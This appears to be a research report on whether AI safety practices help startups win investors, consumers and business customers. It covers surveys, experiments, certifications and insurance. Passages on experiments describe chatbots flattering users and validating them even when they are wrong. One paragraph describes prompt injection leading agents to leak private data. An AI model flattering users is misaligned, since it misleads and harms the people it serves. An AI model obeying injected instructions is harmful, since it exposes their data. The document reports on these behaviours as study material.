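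The researchers explain this as signalling. Investors struggle to judge a young AI company, and patents, which help them judge other technology startups, are less common in AI because software is hard to protect. Investors learn little from a policy, since a startup can copy one and then ignore it. Impink later added, in HEC Paris' *Rethinking AI Ethics Beyond Compliance* (2025), that such policies may lack the oversight boards or audits that would get employees to follow them. Acting on a policy costs more than adopting one, so investors may take such actions as evidence that a startup is well run.

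#### Other explanations

Company size could produce the same pattern. The survey records whether a startup has ever hired a minority or female programmer, and a bigger team is more likely to include one. If a fifth of available programmers fit that description, a team of two has a 36% chance of including at least one, and a team of ten has an 89% chance. Larger startups also have more staff to train and more money for experts, and they tend to have raised more funding.

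The result for three or more actions depends heavily on the question about hiring women and minorities. If startups chose the four actions independently, at the rates in the table, about 70 of the 376 would have taken at least three, and more than nine in ten of those would have made such a hire. Hiring women and minorities may improve a product and is worth doing for other reasons, but it isn't what most people mean by making AI safer.

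Access to data is another possible explanation. According to *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025), 83% of surveyed startups train their models on their customers' data, and startups with such data tend to raise more venture capital later. A startup with plenty of data can more easily discard some, so investors might be paying for the data it kept.

The survey may also be out of date, because it began in early 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Many of today's application startups build on models that did not exist then, and their customers worry about chatbots that invent facts or leak secrets as well as about biased training data. The link between actions and funding might therefore be stronger or weaker now.

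Investors might back a careful startup because they expect customers to value safety, but also because they fear bad publicity or want to be able to sell their stake. The funding result is therefore relevant to whether safety work extends a startup's runway, but it is weak evidence about whether customers choose the product.

#### What a causal effect would require

The signalling explanation requires that investors knew about the actions when they decided to invest, and gave more money because of them. Investors can see some actions more easily than others. They can look up a new programmer on LinkedIn, but they probably hear about a refused contract only from the founder who refused it. Hiring a programmer is still a poor signal, because careful and careless companies pay the same salary.

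The best test would be an experiment. Researchers could show investors descriptions of startups that differ only in whether an outside auditor has tested the product, and give the investors a reason to answer honestly.

Zhang (2023), in *Impact Investing and the Venture Capital Industry*, used an incentivised experiment to study how venture capitalists respond to startups with social or environmental aims. The investors expected these startups to be less profitable and harder to evaluate than similar startups that pursued only profit. Investors who cared more about social goals were more interested in them. Despite the investors' low expectations for profit, such startups were associated with better results later on. If investors reacted the same way to AI safety, a careful startup could have trouble raising money even if it was a good investment.

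Other research on startups supports the idea that promises that are easy to make don't work. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Do startups really care?* summarises four studies by Chan on environmental and social promises. Specific commitments made people think better of a startup, while vague ones made them trust it less. Among more than 2,000 real startups, those with stronger promises had raised more money, though this is again only a correlation. *Business-to-Investor Marketing* (2025) found that passionate language made investors more receptive if the startup also sent costly signals, but otherwise put them off. None of this research was about AI safety, but it fits the finding that an ethics policy alone doesn't increase funding.

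### What founders hear from investors and customers

Interviews give a less flattering picture of investors. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies, including seven in healthcare. The study accepted companies that had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond their second large funding round, so some were further along than the early-stage startups in the claim.

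Many of these founders wanted to be scientifically careful and found that outsiders gave them little credit for it. Two had presented the scientific merits of their technology to investors, who dismissed it as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another said that outsiders wanted to see accuracy of at least 90% and didn't ask what it measured. The company could reach that number by counting a prediction as right if the correct answer was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three.

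One founder trained a medical model on varied data so that it would work for more patients. This lowered its measured accuracy, and the company lost credibility because outsiders compared only that number with those of competitors that used less realistic data. In the larger startup survey, however, considering diversity in training data was one of the actions associated with more funding.

The same founder said that customers were "much more receptive to the FDA stamp than they are to stats", meaning approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. This is the clearest example in the interviews of customers rewarding evidence of safety. But approval was expensive and difficult to get, which was part of the reason another company gave up AI products that an entrepreneur there thought could save lives. It moved to a more profitable product that she considered less useful.

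Some founders thought caution helped them sell. Most who discussed privacy saw protecting it as good in itself, necessary to compete, or an advantage over slower rivals. Several believed that to serve international clients, their product had to work equally well for different racial groups. One put scientific references on the company's website against marketers' advice. This attracted good early customers, though the founder wasn't sure it would make the product a blockbuster.

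A few startups chose investors who suited their values. One had refused clients' requests and was looking for investors who would accept lost sales. Another admitted that being able to turn down money was a luxury. A startup with four months of cash left probably has to take whatever terms it can get.

These are founders' own accounts, with no sales figures to check them against, and Winecoff and Watkins do not claim that their sample is representative. But the interviews show why a founder might do careful work and still gain nothing from it, because the investor or customer has to understand the work or trust someone who has checked it.

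### What investors believe and what they check

More recently, investors have sounded much keener on responsible practices. Reframe Venture, which trains venture capitalists in responsible investing, surveyed 56 of them between September 2025 and February 2026. In *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026), 73% believed that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, rising to 83% among those with more than five years' experience.

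The survey's organisers have a stake in this answer. ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute promote responsible investment. Reframe, which ran the survey with them, offers investors training and a tool for assessing startups' AI practices. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by the survey's research lead, recommends both the training and the tool.

The sample probably leans the same way. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), a newsletter for investors who follow its work, asked readers to fill in the survey. Reframe had 50 replies by then, in December, and wanted 100, but it ended with 56. The 73% therefore represents about 41 people, many of whom may already have cared about the subject.

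Even a representative sample would show only what investors expect. They could be wrong, and none of the published figures compare the returns on careful and careless companies. If careful companies do make more money, good management may explain both their care with AI and their profits, in which case a badly managed startup would gain little by copying the safety work.

An investor's belief could still help a startup raise money, whether or not it is true. But investors would have to find out which startups are careful, and most seem poorly prepared to do so. In the same survey, only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) adds that fewer than half included responsible AI at all in due diligence, the investigation that investors carry out before they commit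 money. It was written by the marketing director of the investment firm Beringea, who helps to run a Reframe programme.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that due diligence could both reward and penalize AI companies, because investors use it to decide where to put their money. They can ask for contracts, records and test results that a startup doesn't publish, so a careful startup could prove its quality to them without an expensive public signal.

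How much due diligence helps depends on what investors ask. UT Ventures' *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026) has them request server logs to confirm that a product is automated, and benchmark scores that compare it with off-the-shelf models. These are sensible protections against exaggerated claims, but a startup could meet both requests and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

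Pressure may also come from limited partners, the pension funds and other institutions that supply venture capitalists with money. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of the limited partners in another survey saw the harms of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. Project Liberty Institute helped produce that survey too. About half of the venture capitalists in the Reframe survey expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised money. If limited partners start to insist on responsible AI, this could affect startups' own funding rounds, though a short written policy might satisfy an investor who is only filling in a form.

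### The missing evidence on revenue and survival

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether responsible practices raise an AI startup's revenue or its chance of survival. Deng and colleagues review studies of how people in industry carry out these practices, not of whether the practices are profitable.

The existing startup surveys cannot easily show whether spending on ethics helps a company survive. Bessen and colleagues drew their sample from Crunchbase, selecting startups that had received funding and were still operating. This would exclude a company that spent heavily on ethics and ran out of cash in 2020, as well as a careless one that collapsed after a scandal. The survey also asked each startup only what it had done so far, so a researcher would have to follow the same companies for several years to see which lasted.

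Such a study would also need far more companies. If half of all AI startups survive for five years and safety work raises the share to 55%, a valuable improvement, researchers would need about 1,560 startups that did the work and 1,560 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they could assign the work at random. With 376 startups, split between those with and without principles as in the larger survey, they could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.

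## Polls and experiments on what consumers will pay for

In 2026, pollsters asked thousands of consumers about AI, and most of the answers were gloomy. Worried people could go looking for a safer product, but these polls rarely make them choose between products, and people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. Economists call such answers stated preferences. Revealed preferences, the choices people make when they have to give something up, are better evidence of whether safety wins customers, but they are harder to collect.

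### How worried consumers are

The research centre AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a June survey of 3,488 adults about AI's growing role in everyday life, concern outweighed excitement for 52%, compared with 37% in 2021, and excitement outweighed concern for 9%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

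No startup can slow down AI as a whole, so these answers are of little use to one. Two other questions, on trust and privacy, come closer to something a company could offer. Bentley University and the pollster Gallup ask people, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Even in 2025, only 3% of 3,007 adults chose "a lot", according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). On privacy, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 71% of 5,119 adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to make that information more secure.

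The results depend on how pollsters word the question. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) offered no such middle option, and 55% expected more harm than good. The missing option may not explain the whole gap, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives.

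Americans may also be unusually worried about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, but that worry is high in Western countries.

### Why distrust need not help the safer seller

People have kept adopting AI while growing more worried about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question changed. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Both surveys show rapid growth, but their levels are hard to reconcile, because more people should say they ever use chatbots than say they used one last week.

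In the February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, more than in any other age group, according to the full report by Pew Research Center (2026). They were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society. In Gallup's survey, only 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Optimism about AI and chatbot use rise together with income but move in opposite directions with age. Among upper-income adults, 66% used chatbots and 23% expected AI to be good for society, compared with 41% and 14% of lower-income adults. Neither comparison shows whether distrust keeps an individual from using AI, because the most distrustful people within each age group may well be the ones who avoid it.

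Price and convenience can matter more than trust. Morga describes a survey by Gallup and the financial services firm Edward Jones in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026). About eight in ten American adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers, and about three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's expertise on money. Yet among people who had sought financial advice in the past year, only a third went to an adviser, while 73% relied on their own internet research and about one in five used AI. Morga notes that hiring an adviser can be expensive, especially for younger people. Edward Jones sells financial advice, so it stands to benefit from the finding that confidence in AI is low, but not from the finding that use of advisers is low.

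General distrust of AI also gives customers no reason to choose one company over another. Suppose a customer thinks an incumbent's AI assistant is worth $25 a month and a startup's is worth $22, and each costs $20. They buy the incumbent's. If a frightening news story lowers the value of both by $4, to $21 and $18, they still buy the incumbent's. If it lowers both by $6, they buy neither. The startup gains only if the customer marks down the incumbent's product by at least $3 more than the startup's, which requires believing that the startup is safer.

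People who distrust companies on AI have little reason to accept one company's account of its own safety. They may prefer a name they know, which would favour the incumbent. In the February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Google's Gemini and 6% used Claude, even though Claude's maker, Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of safety as a selling point. These figures are weak evidence on whether safety attracts customers, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and many consumers may not know what it stands for. But they show that a reputation for safety among people who follow AI doesn't automatically spread to the general public.

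None of these polls compared startups with incumbents. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) comes closest, with net ratings of how far Americans trust various institutions to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14 and large technology companies −18. The difference is small, and "AI companies" probably makes people think of OpenAI more than of a small startup.

The gap between high and low earners may be a more useful number for a young company. People earning at least $100,000 rated AI companies +11, while those earning less than $50,000 rated them −22. A startup that sells an expensive product to well-off consumers may therefore meet less suspicion than the national polls suggest. These ratings don't show whether those consumers would pay extra for safety.

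### An experiment that put a price on privacy

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people's choices cost them real money. They recruited 610 participants from a website for online workers to shop on an imaginary platform. Participants received a base payment of $3.25 and earned coins worth a dollar for every 50.

Each participant chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised. To get the better basket, they had to share some personal data. In two of the three versions, the data might leak to another seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge the participant 30 coins more for a later purchase. One of these versions used answers about participants' preferences, such as their attitude to risk, and the other used their age, gender and income. In the third version,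 participants also shared their age, gender and income, but the data could not leak, and a lottery decided whether they paid a 30-coin surcharge. The possible loss was the same in all three, so any difference in behaviour should come from the idea of a leak.

Half the participants knew that the chance of the loss was 30%. The rest knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the AI basket is worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. At 50%, the worst case, the AI basket is also worth 20.

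| Possible cause of the loss | Used the AI when the chance was 30% | Used the AI when the chance was 10–50% |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge by lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preferences | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of age, gender and income | About 50% | 34% |

When people knew the probability of a data leak, the risk deterred them no more than an ordinary surcharge did. When the probability was vague, the risk cut use of the AI by 14 to 22 percentage points. The difference between the two kinds of data, 42% versus 34%, was small enough to be due to chance.

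A startup might therefore win customers cheaply by publishing a precise figure for the risk. But participants could trust the researchers' figure, while a startup would have to persuade customers to believe its own, and a careless rival could publish a lower one.

#### What people bid for a guarantee

Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a privacy label that would rule out a leak in a second round of shopping. (In the lottery version, they bid to be spared the lottery.) A computer drew a random price from the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Since a participant's bid didn't affect the price, the best strategy was to bid exactly what the label was worth to them.

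The label makes the 35-coin basket safe, and the standard basket already offers 20 coins without any risk, so the label is worth at most 15 coins. People who had turned down the AI should bid 15, while those who had used it should bid less, because their choice showed that the risk bothered them less. If the chance of a leak is known to be 30%, someone who cares only about money should bid their expected loss of 9 coins.

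People who had turned down the AI offered an average of 13.6 coins (about 27 cents) for the label. People who had used it offered 17.7 coins (about 35 cents), which was more than the label could earn them. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people strongly prefer certainty about privacy, and that companies may have good reason to invest in data security.

However, the bids may not measure this. The optimal bid of 15 is the midpoint of the permitted range, so participants who simply guessed a number near the middle would look as if they had calculated correctly. The bids also hardly differed between the three versions. People offered about as much to avoid a lottery as to prevent a leak, which suggests that they were mostly paying to avoid losing money.

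Privacy did seem to matter to participants after their data had leaked. They could change their bids once they learned whether they had suffered a loss. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins, while those who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs. If real customers behave the same way, a startup might find it easier to sell privacy to people whose data has already been stolen.

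Erlei and colleagues point out that their label was perfect and participants fully trusted it, so the results are an upper bound on what a real label could achieve. Real labels are less reliable: Apple's privacy labels sometimes contradict the apps' own policies. The losses in the experiment were also immediate and easy to calculate, whereas a real leak may cause harm years later or not at all. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a small premium for privacy.

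People who bought the label used the AI much more in the second round, 80% against 43%. Trust probably explains part of this difference. But people who had already used the AI bid more, so they were more likely to win the label, and many of them would have used the AI again anyway.

Another second-round result was that participants who had suffered a loss in the first round were more likely than others to use the AI. This seems to contradict the reputation models, which rely on customers leaving a company that lets them down, but the second round had a new platform and a new AI system, so participants had no chance to punish the company that had failed them. The result may also simply reflect who likes AI, since only people who had used the AI in the first round could suffer a loss.

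#### From coins to subscriptions

The experiment's prices are a poor guide to what a real product could charge, because a 30% chance of losing almost the whole value of a purchase is far worse than the risk most consumers face. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs the user $100. A user who cares only about money would pay up to $1 a year to prevent it. If a startup hired a safety engineer for $250,000 a year who prevented every leak, it would need 250,000 subscribers paying the extra $1 to cover the salary.

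If users dislike leaks so much that they would pay ten times the expected loss to avoid them, the startup would need 25,000 users. It would need only about 1,500 new subscribers if safety attracted them at the full price of $20 a month and the startup kept 70 cents of each dollar after the cost of running the product. But safety can attract subscribers only if they notice the difference between products.

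### Whether consumers can tell which product is safer

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people understand what an AI will do on their behalf. In January 2025 they gave 300 Americans economic decisions, such as how much money to bet or to give to a stranger. Participants then predicted the average choice that OpenAI's GPT-4o made for a human user in the same situations, and earned a small bonus if they were accurate.

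In every problem, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people had chosen than to what the AI had chosen. With 100 tokens to share, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In a game where two players can cooperate or betray each other, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that the AI would cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time.

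Participants also expected the AI to resemble them, so generous people predicted more generosity from it than selfish people did. Those who had used AI more did not make more accurate predictions, which matters because founders might hope that customers will learn to recognise a well-behaved product by using it.

If customers already assume that an AI shares their preferences, a startup that spends money to make this true gets little credit. He and colleagues show in a theoretical model that an improvement can even leave users worse off, because people who overrate the AI respond by handing it decisions they should have made themselves.

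The experiment was about preferences over money, and people may be better at spotting a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer models may behave more as people expect. He and his colleagues think people will probably keep expecting the AI to choose as they would, since people with different preferences cannot all be right about the same answer.

#### A chatbot that flatters its users

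Consumers sometimes prefer the product that is worse for them. In earlier experiments, sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, made people less willing to repair their conflicts with others. Yet users trusted these chatbots more and rated them more highly than chatbots that pushed back.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warnings reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence on users. They recruited 2,800 people online and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. A quarter saw no warning, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."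 A stronger one added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. With the two stronger ones, participants trusted the chatbot less, saw it as less objective, and said they were less likely to use it again. The effect on stated likelihood of reuse was small, at 0.15 standard deviations for the middle banner and 0.11 for the strongest. With an effect of 0.15, about 56% of the people who saw no warning would rate their likelihood of reuse higher than the average person who saw the middle banner did, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

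No banner clearly changed how strongly participants believed they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. Some of their estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects slightly above that, so the stronger warnings may have helped a little. But those warnings clearly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more than they protected people from it.

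Both results are awkward for a careful startup. Users may like its chatbot less if it makes the chatbot less flattering. If it keeps the flattery but warns users about it, they become slightly less likely to return, a loss that a rival avoids by giving no warning. Some customers seem to enjoy a less safe product, though Daniela Amodei may be right in saying that none ask for one.

The experiment didn't offer a second chatbot, so it can't show whether people who read the warning would have switched to a more honest one. It also measured only what participants said about returning, rather than whether they returned. A company could test this properly by letting users choose between the original chatbot and a more honest one for a month and counting how many stayed with each.

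### Whether talk of danger puts customers off

Some critics think that companies would sell more by mentioning safety less. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that the word "safety" reminds people of danger. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s American airlines avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Safety information moved into the compulsory briefing before take-off, which airlines now often present as a comic film or a song.

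Gioino contrasts this with a television advertisement by Anthropic. It opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition cameras and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had thought it was satire, though he had reason to mock a competitor's advertisement. Gioino thinks such messages make the whole industry look dangerous, including Anthropic.

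Dario Amodei rejects this explanation. In a post that Gioino describes, he wrote that people dislike AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, not because company leaders talk about risk. The polls can't settle the dispute, because opinion of AI has worsened while Anthropic has been issuing warnings and people have also been worrying about their jobs. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

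The airline comparison is an analogy, and Gioino gives no sales figures comparing airlines that mentioned safety with those that didn't. Flying was also already regulated when airlines stopped talking about safety, so passengers could assume that any airline met a legal minimum. Buyers of AI products can assume much less, so they may not know how safe a product is if the company says nothing about it.

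The two experiments on warnings and risks provide indirect evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues' results slightly support Gioino, since specific warnings about a product made people trust it less. But their banners described a fault in the chatbot and offered no remedy, whereas a company that talks about safety usually claims to have fixed something. The privacy experiment suggests that vagueness is much of what puts people off, since the threat of a leak deterred them only when they didn't know how likely it was.

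If that carries over to advertising, a startup selling to consumers would do better to make a narrow promise that someone can check, such as deleting conversations after 30 days, than to warn that AI might be catastrophic.

Gioino accepts that engineers, investors and corporate buyers take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, but suspects they would have trusted the company anyway.

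## What business customers check before they buy

Before buying, a business customer can require a seller to answer questions, show an auditor's report and run a trial. Few consumers can do this, so business customers ought to find it easier to recognise a safer product and pay for it. But they may spend most of their effort checking things other than how the AI behaves.

### One purchase, from questionnaire to renewal

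Suppose a startup with twelve employees wants to sell software that writes medical notes to a hospital. The order of checks before a purchase varies between buyers, and small buyers skip some of them.

A few doctors may already be using the software before the hospital formally considers buying it. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimate that 27% of business spending on AI applications starts with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. They surveyed about 500 American business buyers for Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. One company they describe, n8n, signed formal contracts only after hundreds of a customer's employees were actively using its product. A startup that sells this way has to please individual users long before anyone asks about safety.

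The hospital's security team then sends a questionnaire. The dominant one in finance and healthcare, according to the anonymous website stateofai.pages.dev, is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, whose 2026 edition has a section on AI governance. The team can drop a startup that leaves answers blank, and a twelve-person company may have nobody whose job is to fill them in. According to tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, most AI products can't be sold to regulated companies for this reason.

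A hospital's lawyers and privacy staff settle the terms for patients' data. The *Enterprise AI Vendor Security Assessment Questionnaire*, a template from the software vendor Polygraf AI, asks whether the seller trains its models on the customer's data, whether it keeps the data and which other companies handle it. Some answers rule a seller out. This step could be difficult for the many startups that train their models on customers' data. A startup that builds its application on another company's model also needs that company to accept terms the hospital finds acceptable.

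The security team usually wants an auditor's report too. If a startup promises to have one by a certain date, the hospital may wait, or it may pick a rival that already has one.

Business customers also ask about AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has added 47 AI questions to its standard questionnaire. Accent Technologies' *How to Answer the AI Section of a Security Questionnaire*, a vendor's guide, warns that such questions can arrive days before a deal is due to close, and that vague answers can push the deal into the next quarter. A startup with four months of cash may not survive the delay.

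The department that will use the software normally runs the pilot, and it is the best judge of whether the notes are accurate. Tully and colleagues found that once a company commits to exploring a product, 47% of AI deals reach full use, compared with 25% for traditional software. However, some buyers cannot test properly. In a survey of 123 senior operators reported by Fortune (2026), a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. These buyers have to rely on documents or on a vendor whose name they know.

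A hospital's lawyers and risk managers negotiate who pays if the software gives a made-up dose and a patient is hurt. A small startup's own guarantee is worth little, so the hospital may insist on insurance or decline to buy.

At renewal, the department decides whether the software is still worth its price, and the security team may reopen its review. Large buyers are adding 20 to 40 AI questions before they renew contracts, according to stateofai.pages.dev's *When a Customer Sends You an AI Questionnaire*. A startup could therefore face these questions for the first time from an existing customer.

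### What the certificates cover

Buyers probably request a SOC 2 report more often than any other document. Pierce (2026), whose firm sells SOC 2 audits, explains in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that an independent accounting firm examines a company's security controls, and also its handling of availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity if the company chooses to include them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time, so a startup cannot get a Type 2 report in the week before a sale.

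ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares several such standards by what each requires on hallucination. Three of its authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. They disclose this and mention drawbacks of AIUC-1, such as its burden on companies and its frequent changes.

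| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's security controls | A company's management of AI | A particular AI agent |
| Who checks | An independent accounting firm | An accredited certification body | An auditor that AIUC accredits, with technical tests by AIUC |
| Requirement on hallucination | None specific to AI | The company defines and documents its own checks | Specific safeguards and a passing score in tests |
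| Main omission | Risks specific to AI agents | Any minimum performance for the product | The company's wider management of AI, and its cloud and model suppliers |

A startup could therefore hold the first two and still sell software that regularly invents diagnoses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the startup had a process for checking its product, but not that the product met any particular standard of accuracy.

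AIUC-1 comes much closer to testing whether a product is safe, but it has weaknesses. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to certify and with which tools and data. The seller also picks the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the certificate covers the version they will use.

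AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified dangerous agents. This incentive is real but weaker for harms that the policy excludes or that take years to appear.

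#### When a certificate is cheap to fake

Spence's signalling model implies that a certificate is informative only if it is harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence and sent customers to auditors who approved reports without real checks. If this is true, careless companies could get certified as easily as careful ones. Delve denied the allegations and said that it only supplies templates and passes information to independent auditors, whom customers may choose themselves, according to The American Bazaar.

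If the allegations against Delve are true, a careless startup could buy the same SOC 2 report as a careful one for the same fee and with much less work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that companies relying on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk. Buyers who take that risk seriously will trust certificates less, and honest startups will gain less from what they spent on theirs.

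### Mostly data security

Most of these checks are about whether the seller will lose or misuse the customer's data. All the questions Polygraf highlights are of this kind, and SOC 2 is mainly about security. Even some of the newer AI documents have the same emphasis. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 243 controls (Braidwood, 2026, *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026*), but Trout and colleagues found none specifically about hallucination. The nearest is a general requirement to validate the system's output.

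AIUC-1 includes separate domains for security, safety and society. Zeltser warns that some controls in the safety and society domains depend on judgement, and that a company can satisfy them with documents alone. The parts of the standard most closely related to protecting strangers may therefore also be the easiest to pass with paperwork.

Founders seem to see the subject similarly. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that several founders interviewed in September 2026, during a public argument about rogue AI, were thinking about cybersecurity. The co-founder of Town, which makes an AI assistant, said continuous security monitoring had become cheap enough to be worthwhile.

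Security and behaviour overlap more in AI agents than in ordinary software. An agent that reads outside documents may follow instructions hidden in one. If it can also see private data and send messages, an attacker can use it to steal that data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot that did not require the user to click on anything. A hospital that asks only about encryption and passwords would miss this kind of flaw.

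Ordinary security controls may do little about AI accidents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) describes a podcast in which Erin Kenneally said that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, so it benefits if the usual evidence looks inadequate. The figure also depends on what counts as an AI incident, since a firewall would not stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.

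The pilot is the step most likely to reveal how the model behaves. A department that tries the software for a month will notice on the first day if it is slow or clumsy, and will notice common errors, but will probably miss rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one note in 10,000 and the doctors write 2,000 notes during the pilot, there is about an 82% chance that they see no such mistake.

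### How insurers put a price on safety

If an insurer charges a careful startup less, the startup saves money by being safe even when its customers can't see the difference. But insurers are mostly still deciding whether to cover AI at all.

Many older business insurance policies never mention AI and may cover it by default. Since January 2026, new standard forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, have let insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and cover professional mistakes, which applies to almost any use or development of AI.

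Nobody seems to know how many customers these exclusions affect. An executive who helped write Verisk's forms said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them; the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra instead (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

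An insurance exclusion for AI errors treats careful and careless companies alike, so it doesn't directly reward safety. It might do so indirectly, because a hospital that has lost its cover for AI errors would have to pay for them itself, which gives it more reason to choose a careful supplier.

#### A premium that depends on test results

Specialist policies can reward safety more directly. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers set premiums by multiplying the likely size of a loss by its probability, adjusting for factors such as the system's design and the customer's industry, and dividing by one minus the profit margin. Performance tests would help estimate the probability, and attempts to break the system would show how bad a loss could get.

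Suppose a startup's product has a 2% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and the insurer wants a 20% margin. If the other adjustments cancel out, the premium is $40,000 / 0.8 = $50,000 a year. If safety work halves the probability and the insurer believes the test results, the premium falls to $25,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the saving would cover only a tenth of a safety engineer's $250,000 salary. If the hospital buys the policy instead, it gets the saving, and the startup gains only by charging more for its software.

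Insurance could be valuable to a startup mainly because it lets the startup offer guarantees that its own cash could not cover. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million and its rival Armilla up to $25 million, according to Leung and colleagues. Armilla also sells a warranty for AI products, which helps vendors stand out when selling to large companies. Another startup, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

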